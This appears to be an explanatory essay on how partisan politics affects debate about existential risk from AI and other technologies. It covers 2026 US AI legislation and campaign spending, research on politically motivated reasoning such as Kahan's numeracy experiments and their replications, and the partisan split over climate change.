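# How Party Politics Affects Discussion of Existential Risk from Advanced Technology

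## What does it mean for existential risk to become a political subject?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he reserved the term for outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People might survive the second kind of catastrophe, for instance a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, but he added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. Some scholars in the humanities still object to the distinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that it sets the bar needlessly high and demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category.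 Better estimates of the danger would not settle this dispute, because it is about what deserves attention.

Three technologies dominate the discussion. People worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than humans will pursue goals nobody intended, or that a small group will use them to seize power. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria altered to spread more easily or kill more often, and they could escape from a laboratory or be used as a weapon. Nuclear war would cause direct destruction, and its smoke could cool the climate and ruin harvests. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes at length his warning against treating these numbers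 as objective or precise. There is no record of past extinctions to check them against. With so little evidence, people rely heavily on sources they trust, which in politics often means a party.

Legislators mostly work with risks smaller than extinction. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pitched members of Congress a draft law that defined catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A politician can vote for such a bill without holding any view about human extinction.

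### Laws, attention, division and hostility

Politicisation is the process by which a question becomes publicly contested in politics. People use the word loosely for at least four things: advocates asking for laws, voters paying attention, parties taking opposite sides, and supporters of those parties disliking one another. A question can attract plenty of lawmaking and attention without dividing the parties much or making their supporters hostile to one another. AI was fairly close to this in 2026.

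Asking for laws on an issue makes it political but does not tie it to one party. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a joint House bill on AI, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The bill drew many objections, some of the sharpest from a Republican state legislator.

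Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give a question, whatever they think about it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, which voters know from local building disputes and power bills, so the 56% does not measure fear of extinction. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), polls before the election suggested that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues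 that decide their votes.

Party polarisation means that supporters or politicians of rival parties move apart on a question. One test is whether political leanings predict what people want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, respondents chose between hypothetical schemes of AI regulation that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government rules or self-regulation by companies, and national or international control. Left-right ideology did not strongly predict choices on any of the three. The preference for safety over innovation was much stronger among people who saw AI as a serious risk than among those who did not. This is decent evidence that opinion had not divided along left-right lines. It is weaker evidence about parties, since ideology and party membership are different things, and no evidence about politicians, who can split before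 their voters do.

*The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes how Democrats and Republicans increasingly call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and avoid each other socially. It traces this to partisanship as a social identity. People who agree on every clause of an AI law may therefore still despise each other for how they vote. State legislatures offer a friendlier example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, told a panel that state lawmakers work on such bills across party lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

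Attention might turn into division through party cues and identity-protective reasoning. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders hold a position, and supporters may use it to form their own. This can be a sensible shortcut on a technical subject. Identity-protective reasoning goes further, in that people judge evidence by whether it supports their group's view.

### The people and the money

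Much of the early thinking about AI risk came from people who distrusted politics. The rationalist community gathered around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded in 2009 to improve reasoning. Its first subjects included AI risk and, thanks to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", the danger of partisan thinking. Moderators promote some LessWrong posts to the frontpage for all readers and leave others on the author's personal blog.

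Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, grew up around Oxford at about the same time. Its members talk on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two communities overlap, though many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no special interest in AI. The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has paid for a large share of the research on existential risk. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and critics cite this when they call the movement's warnings self-interested.

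Advocacy groups take arguments about existential risk to governments. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute became widely known in 2023 through public statements on the dangers of AI. Most such groups call themselves nonpartisan, meaning that they favour no party, though they may still campaign for laws. Many advocates also practise single-issue discipline, which means that their own cause is the only political question they discuss publicly.

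By 2026 two networks were spending on elections, with AI money on both sides:

- Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded it. Its arm Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei was among the network's funders, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported.
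- Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Scripps News put its funding at $125 million, from donors who include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. One affiliate, Think Big, handles Democratic candidates, and another, American Mission, handles Republicans.

Neither network belongs to a party, and Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the backlash against their spending also came from both parties. But among their donors, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to the Republican side, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Voters who notice the donors may take a party cue from a campaign that its organisers designed to avoid giving one.

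Critics on the left mostly target the companies. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants Democrats to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", as Miller and colleagues reported. Someone who holds that view may welcome safety rules while doubting the motives of any AI executive who talks about extinction. On the right, libertarians fear the regulator. The Cato Institute accepts that advanced AI carries risks but worries that a safety law would let a president shut down the models of companies he dislikes, so it wants a narrow, objective threshold for action and a hearing before a judge. Republicans like Fiefia favour safety rules and defend the right of states to write them.

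### American institutions

In the 2025–26 cycle, federal law lets one person give at most $3,500 per election directly to a candidate. This limit does not apply to donations to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors, but a donor can be an organisation that keeps its own backers private.

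Charities work under much tighter rules. In the United States, a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts may lobby for laws within limits, but it may not support or oppose any candidate. It can publish a study showing that a bill would reduce the risk of catastrophe, for example, but it cannot tell readers to vote for the bill's author. Another kind of nonprofit, the social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, do some election work and keep its donors' names private, though those donors get no tax deduction. Some groups therefore pair two kinds of organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying. On the industry's side, Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, as HR NEWS noted.

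A party's voters choose its candidate in a primary, and in a district that party always wins, the primary effectively decides who takes the seat. Because few people vote in primaries, outside money can have more influence. Primaries also allow a fight over AI within a single party. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, Leading the Future spent $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit.

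Passing a federal law is harder than stopping one. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats held 56 Senate seats after the midterms. An ordinary AI bill would therefore need at least four votes from outside the party, and then either Donald Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Advocates who want a statute have a practical reason to stay on speaking terms with both parties, whatever they think of nonpartisanship as a principle.

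States write laws too. Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It can be a ceiling, which bars states from going further than Congress, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. Trahan moved towards a floor in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An industry representative on Keith's panel argued that conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones. Fiefia replied in effect that states can test ideas while Congress stalls. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to the Obernolte–Trahan bill's three-year limit on state action because AI changes too fast. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which government should deal with it.

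### From forum posts to the midterms

- February 2007: Yudkowsky publishes "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings AI risk to a general readership.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
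- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
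- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 2025: Newsom signs a narrower safety law, SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan propose their bill, and Bores loses his primary.
- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, in an election that AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* linked to anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption.

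## Do people reason worse once a question has party sides?

On LessWrong, people who want to keep party politics out of a discussion usually cite *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which Yudkowsky wrote in February 2007. The forum's rules on political posts grew from it. In this short essay, Yudkowsky makes a strong claim about how people think when a question has sides, but his advice is fairly modest and milder than the title suggests. Psychologists have since run many experiments on claims like his. The best of them suggest that the bias is real but moderate, and give little support to the popular idea that clever people are the most biased.

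### The 2007 essay

Yudkowsky writes that politics in early human groups affected people's survival, sex lives, wealth, allies and reputation, and that being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. In his view, people who argue about the minimum wage today still act on instincts that evolved for those stakes.

He gives no evidence for this, and the argument has a gap. People facing that kind of danger would benefit from saying what their allies wanted to hear, but they could do that while privately believing something else. To explain distorted thinking, he must also assume that sincere believers made more convincing allies than pretenders did. That may well be true, but the experiments on party bias do not test it.

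Yudkowsky writes that "arguments are soldiers": once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy. Conceding a point feels like treachery. On this account, someone who wants a higher minimum wage will resist a sound study showing job losses, even though she could accept the study and still think the rise worthwhile. Even people who weigh evidence fairly as scientists, he writes, can become "slogan-chanting zombies" when an issue has a Blue or a Green position (his stand-ins for rival parties).

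Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI. Courses on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, used a standard puzzle: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Is Nixon a pacifist? Any two conflicting categories would teach the same logic. Yudkowsky asks what using Nixon adds, apart from distracting readers and making Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He suspects that whoever wrote the puzzle just enjoyed taking a dig at Republicans.

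Yudkowsky's advice is mostly about such digs. He suggests that writers avoid examples from current politics when making a point about science or reasoning. If the point is about politics, they can use a historical example such as Louis XVI. He would freely discuss subjects that do involve a party, such as attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, whether or not it deserves the blame. Some readers may be Republicans who think only a few rogues are responsible.

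He says he is not asking people to be apolitical, and he calls politics an important place for individuals to apply their reasoning. An advocate could follow his advice and still lobby full-time for an AI law. But he thinks politics is a terrible place to learn or discuss rationality, "unless all the discussants are already rational". The most famous experiment in this area seemed to show that this exception was wrong, and that skilled reasoners were the worst affected.

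### Skin cream and handguns

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wanted to know why the public keeps fighting over risks when good evidence is easy to find. He favoured identity-protective reasoning as the explanation, rather than a lack of skill in understanding the evidence. People depend on friends, relatives and colleagues who share their values, and some factual beliefs have come to signal membership of such a group. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she could lose friends or even work for holding an opinion her group rejects. She therefore has good reason, as an individual, to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps her in good standing. If everyone does the same, society is slow to recognise real dangers. Kahan's explanation relies only on present-day social pressure, unlike Yudkowsky's.

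Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, set the two explanations against each other. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Then they showed each person a small table of results from an invented study. For some people the study was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. For others it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same in both. One version of the skin-cream table looked like this:

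| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Rashes often clear up without treatment, so judging whether the cream helped requires comparing the share of people who improved in each row. Many people look only at the top row and decide that the cream helped because 223 is far more than 75. Others read down the first column and compare 223 with 107. According to McGill University's article on the puzzle, this overlooks the sizes of the groups, since 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not.

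The right method is to compare proportions. Among people who used the cream, 223 out of 298 got better, or 75%. Among people who did not use it, 107 out of 128 got better, or 84%. So the cream users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

They also made a version with the column headings swapped, which reverses the right answer. They did the same with the handgun table, whose columns counted the cities where crime rose and those where it fell. Each person saw one of the four versions. If a quick reading suggests to a supporter of gun control that bans increase crime, she has a motive to look again, and if she is good with numbers she will find the mistake. If it suggests that bans reduce crime, she may stop there.

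Most people (59%) got the puzzle wrong. In the skin cream version, party made no meaningful difference, but numeracy helped a great deal, and 75% of those in the top tenth on the numeracy test were right. In the handgun version, only 57% of the top tenth were right. Numerate liberals did much better than other liberals when the correct answer was that bans reduce crime, but had no clear advantage when the correct answer was that bans increase it. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern.

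Kahan and colleagues measured the bias by comparing partisans whose side the correct answer favoured with partisans whose side it hurt. They estimated a gap between the two groups of 25 percentage points among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test, and 45 points among people with seven. This made the paper famous, because it suggested that people use their intelligence to defend their side. However, the 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase might have been as small as 4. The estimate also came from a single political topic.

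An unexpected result that got less attention was that people of average politics and numeracy were about 26 percentage points more likely to solve the handgun puzzle when the right answer was that crime went up. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people, whatever their politics, already expected a ban to fail. If so, prior expectations can change how people read a table about as much as party loyalty does.

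### Repeating the experiment

If Kahan was right about numerate people, then teaching people to reason better would make political arguments worse, which would be a problem for a forum founded to teach reasoning. An Australian team found the same pattern as Kahan, but several other teams did not. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's site, disputed an early failure to find it by Ballarini and Sloman, who had been testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan and Peters argued more generally that small samples of whoever was available could not settle the matter.

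Later studies were harder to dismiss. In 2021, Persson and colleagues ran a replication with 3,000 participants after publicly registering their analysis plan. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the replication did not show that numeracy generally increases political bias, though other researchers class its results as mixed.

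Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the most persuasive test, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a high-quality random sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in Kahan's original study, and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was representative enough. They kept the numbers from Kahan's table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes.

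Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their political side. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer, and the bias was the same size at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the only topic in the original study, the bias was if anything larger among less numerate people, the reverse of the original result. It was 19 points for people with below-average numeracy and about 2 points for the rest, although the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

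This partly supports Yudkowsky's exception for people who are already rational. Skill helps people find answers they dislike as well as ones they like. But it does not seem to remove their bias towards their own side, so highly numerate partisans would make fewer mistakes than other people and still be biased.

This bias does not appear on every topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though American politicians had fought bitterly over all four subjects. On climate change, the 2024 study *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people favoured results that matched their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at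 telling the outcomes of two invented studies apart, but the data could not settle whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own view. A philosophical paper, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, calls the science "hardly settled", which seems fair for individual topics, but the evidence that numerate people are more biased in general is now weak.

### Following the party

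Most people hear whether their party supports a policy but never see a table of data about it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of generous and strict welfare schemes. When the descriptions didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous scheme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen added that their own party supported a scheme, they tended to support it too, even if it clashed with their ideology. The students denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents. Cohen also found that the party label changed what they believed the facts about the scheme were.

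Students reading about an unfamiliar scheme are easy to sway. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a more realistic test in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, so they could truthfully tell some people that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to adopt the position they were told he held, whether it was liberal or conservative. Many self-described conservatives also adopted it, even when it was liberal.

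Arguments can still persuade partisans when their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this across 24 issues with more than 4,500 people in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They showed participants arguments and evidence for a policy position, and told some of them that their own party's leader held the opposite view. The leader's view pulled people towards it, often more strongly than the arguments did, but the arguments moved people by about as much as they would have without the leader's view. This is encouraging for advocates, and hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans dismiss every opposing argument.

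A speaker's party and opinions usually go together, which makes them hard to separate. Kim, Seckin and colleagues used a chatbot to separate them in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their view. The chatbot then posed as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

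People felt warmer towards the other party after meeting someone from it who agreed with them, and the gap between their feelings for the two parties shrank by about 11%. It shrank by about 7% after they met someone from their own party who disagreed with them, mostly because they liked their own party a little less. Their opinions on the issue hardly changed in any version, and at least a month later almost all the effects had gone.

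In this experiment, a fellow party member who disagreed did not change people's minds, whereas in Cohen's the party's position largely decided what students thought. However, Kim and colleagues used a chatbot rather than a party leader, and they let people choose an issue on which they already had a view, while Cohen's students had no settled view of the scheme they read about. Together with Barber and Pope's finding about people who know little about politics, this contrast suggests that party signals matter most when people have not yet made up their minds.

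### Starting from different beliefs

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show party loyalty distorting people's reasoning. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about guns or taxes, and it is reasonable to judge new evidence partly by what one already believes. Two people can therefore respond differently to the same study even if neither is protecting a party identity.

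A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both hear of a study that found a reduction. They agree that there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case it gives the right answer nine times in ten, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its answer is a coin flip. The probability of this finding is then:

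- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, if bans really do reduce crime;
- 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, if they do not.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence. Here it requires both people to multiply their odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Ann's odds rise from 4:1 to about 9.3:1, which takes her from 80% to 90% confidence. Bob's rise from 0.25:1 to about 0.58:1, which takes him from 20% to 37%. Both have moved in the same direction but still disagree.

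They should also change their minds about whether the study is sound. The result matched what Ann expected, so she now thinks the study is 60% likely to be sound. It surprised Bob, so his estimate falls to 34%. Bob has followed the rule exactly, though someone who heard only his low opinion of the study might accuse him of defending his party.

Kahan and colleagues asked people what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, and prior beliefs have no bearing on a figure such as 223 out of 298. But they can reasonably affect how hard someone checks an answer. An accountant who gets a surprising total adds up the column again, and may not bother when the total looks right. That habit would produce much of the pattern Kahan found. Participants may also have given their opinion of gun control instead of answering the question, or worked out the right answer and then chosen the one that supported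 their side. The handgun study was also weaker evidence than the skin-cream trial, because researchers had assigned the patients to groups while the cities had chosen their own laws, and cities that ban handguns may differ from other cities in many ways.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of belief from that of political loyalty by asking people for their views before showing them the table. After adjustment for those views, people were still about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political side, and about 6 points more likely when it matched their earlier belief. This is the best evidence that loyalty has some effect of its own, but it is not conclusive. A single survey answer measures belief only roughly, and any belief it misses could look like loyalty in the results.

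By contrast, Yu and Opfer found that among 1,000 Americans recruited online in 2021, people's stated attitudes to gun control produced Kahan's pattern, but party and ideology did not. Expectations about the skin cream, a non-political topic, also produced it. These results should be treated with caution because the researchers had not originally planned this analysis and participants solved the puzzle only about half the time, no better than guessing. On the gun question, overall accuracy was about the same whether or not people liked the answer, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers took numeracy into account.

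They also found that accuracy on the first attempt rose from 43% to 56% when they drew the same numbers as shaded lines instead of a table. The lines helped as much on questions about skin cream as on questions about guns. That 13-point gain is larger than the 9-point effect of political side in Stagnaro's study, though the samples were too different for an exact comparison. Much of what looks like political bias may be ordinary confusion, which clear presentation can reduce.

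### How much of the 2007 claim survives

Political division makes people's reasoning somewhat worse. People tend to read evidence in favour of their own side, even if they are good with numbers. An effect of around 9 points is large enough to matter in a close public argument, but it is far too small to suggest that scientists stop reasoning when a question becomes political. The experiments also give little support to the idea that partisans ignore the other side's arguments.

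Yudkowsky's advice to avoid political examples holds up better than his psychological claims. In Kahan's experiment, the most numerate people did worse on the same arithmetic when it was about handguns instead of skin cream. A teacher who wants students to learn the arithmetic loses nothing by using the skin cream version. The advice is less helpful to someone whose subject is an actual law, since they have to discuss the politics.

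Yudkowsky was worried about arguments among people who know one another, but nearly all these studies put one person alone in front of a screen with very little at stake. People arguing in front of others may cling to a position to avoid losing face, but someone in the group may also point out that the proportions are wrong. Experiments on isolated individuals cannot show which effect is stronger, so they are only indirect evidence about how a forum or a legislature reasons.

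### Why existential risk is exposed

New crime figures come out every year, and although they are open to dispute, people who are badly wrong about gun laws will eventually encounter facts that contradict their view. The only evidence about extinction comes from accidents, near misses, laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments, and most of it fits more than one view of the danger. In terms of the worked example, this evidence multiplies everyone's odds by a number near 1, so people end up close to where they started and any bias in their starting point remains.

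People's initial beliefs come largely from others. Kahan and colleagues point out that everyone, including scientists, relies on far more science than they could personally check. People manage this by working out who knows what, which they are good at, and they usually consult those who share their general outlook. This works well for most subjects, but it begins to fail when a factual belief comes to signal membership in one political group, because people on each side then learn from different experts.

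Beliefs about AI risk depend unusually heavily on this kind of trust. Voters cannot check for themselves whether a model would pursue goals of its own, and the researchers who can study this disagree. If most of the prominent people who warn about extinction seem to belong to one party, supporters of the other party may doubt them for the same reason that Bob doubted the study. They find the claim unlikely and have no independent way to check whether the people making it are reliable. A more alarming warning could lower their trust further. Politics can reduce trust in this way without making anyone reason badly, so lessons in critical thinking would not restore it.

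Kahan's point about incentives also applies here. One voter's belief about extinction makes almost no difference to whether it happens, but an unwelcome opinion can quickly hurt her standing with her friends. An engineer who decides whether to release a model has different incentives, because her mistakes could have real consequences. A politician's beliefs matter too, but he also has more to lose by breaking with the party.

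This does not mean that AI risk must divide the parties. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become badges of identity. Americans of both parties agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and they have not split over radiation from mobile phones, even though few people understand that technological risk. They think a question can become a badge by accident or because someone finds it useful to make it one. Once it has, they argue, more scientific education will not end the conflict, so it is better to keep factual questions from becoming partisan in the first place.

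## How did climate change, nuclear winter and pandemic research become partisan?

Climate change is the best-documented case of a factual question becoming a marker of party identity, because Gallup has polled Americans about it since 1989. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compares the polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans worried about global warming almost equally. A gap had opened by 2000, and by 2010 it was wider than on any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration.

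Beliefs about the facts also diverged by party. The figures below for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber, and the rest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll.

| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% |
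| | 2026 | 90% | 28% |

Most of the early partisan gap on climate change came from Democrats becoming convinced, although people usually attribute it to Republicans turning against the science. Between 1998 and 2008, Democrats moved 30 points on the first question and Republicans only 6. After that, Republicans moved more than Democrats. Only 6% of Republicans now worry a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

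Republicans' views on climate policy differ by age. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change. Among Republicans, the figure was 48% for those under 30 and 21% for those aged 50 and over.

Politicians divided over the environment long before voters did. Guber notes that votes in Congress on environmental questions have always tended to follow party lines, while studies from the 1970s to the 1990s found that party was a weak predictor of how much ordinary people cared. She also found that the later divide among the public extended beyond climate change. She added up people's worry about six environmental problems, including air pollution and the loss of rainforests, on a scale from 0 to 18. In 1990,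 the predicted score for a liberal Democrat was 1 point higher than for a conservative Republican, with other traits held at their averages. By 2010, the gap was 4.5 points. Events specific to climate change therefore cannot fully explain the divide.

### Industry, politicians and the news

The best-known explanation is corporate influence. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how conservative think tanks, industry groups and a few contrarian scientists spent decades spreading doubt about climate science. Journalists who wanted to sound balanced then passed the doubt on to the public.

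*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, by two political scientists, disputes the last step. It was published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often argues with mainstream environmental groups. The two had examined American news coverage from the 1980s to 2014 and found that people who denied climate change never appeared in more than a quarter of the articles. Industry groups appeared more often, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of the 1997 Kyoto treaty on emissions. About 8% of articles favoured the deniers' case or treated it as equal to the scientific consensus.

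The same researchers think Republicans were reacting to Democrats. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of the news, and found that doubt about climate change among Republicans was associated with how often Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage. Their essay reports that the Democratic messages tended to come before the doubt. At times Democrats featured in more than half of all climate stories, and over 90% of their messages supported the science or called for action. Republicans featured less and less, and their messages were far less consistent. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science.

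In 2007, the year after he released the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, former Democratic vice president Al Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News's stories on climate change. Republicans who watched Fox that year mostly heard about climate change in connection with a politician they had probably voted against.

Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more doubt about it. The experiment helps establish cause, which polls alone cannot do. For instance, Democrats talk more about the climate when a bill is pending, and Republicans might be reacting to the bill.

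However, Gore's film cannot have started the division, because the parties were already 20 points apart on the cause of warming in 2001, five years before its release. An older Gallup analysis points to 1997, when conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the Kyoto treaty and the evidence behind it. A count of newspaper and television stories would miss Limbaugh's programme, which was on talk radio. Guber cites a study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues from the same months, which found that overall opinion barely changed during the Kyoto debate but a party divide began to form.

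Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry campaign may have influenced Republican office-holders. If it did, the two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Companies could have persuaded politicians, whose voters then followed them, even if few voters read anything an oil company had paid for. The news analysis would then show that journalists were mostly not to blame, but it would not show the same for the companies.

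Other evidence supports the idea that political leaders influence public opinion. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were much more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. This is what one would expect if the doubt came from political talk, since politicians often argue about climate change but rarely about evolution. Guber found something similar in 2010. Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and strong partisans may simply be more confident. Still, the result casts doubt on campaigns that assume informing people will make them worry.

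### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies that tested this. In the main experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation to address the warming, and others evaluated a free-market policy, such as one based on new green technology.

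When the proposed remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. Campbell and Kay then tested a remedy that liberals would dislike, using violent break-ins as the problem. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

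The design is clever because the forecast stayed the same while the remedy changed. But the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so each percentage is probably based on a few dozen Republicans. With 25 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on a 33-point difference would be about 25 points either way. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate of its size is too imprecise to rely on, and Campbell and Kay called for larger samples.

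Surveys cannot easily show whether people oppose a policy because they doubt the problem or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change predicted support for climate policies, especially among Republicans and independents, but they point out that the influence could run in either direction.

Zhou (2016) tested whether presenting climate change differently could win over conservatives. In March 2014, 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents took part in the study, which used eight persuasive passages that varied in content and source. None of the passages worked, and Republicans who read one became more resistant to climate action than those who had only been asked to think about the issue. This doesn't contradict Campbell and Kay's solution aversion hypothesis, because Zhou changed the arguments but still asked about government action rather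 than a different remedy.

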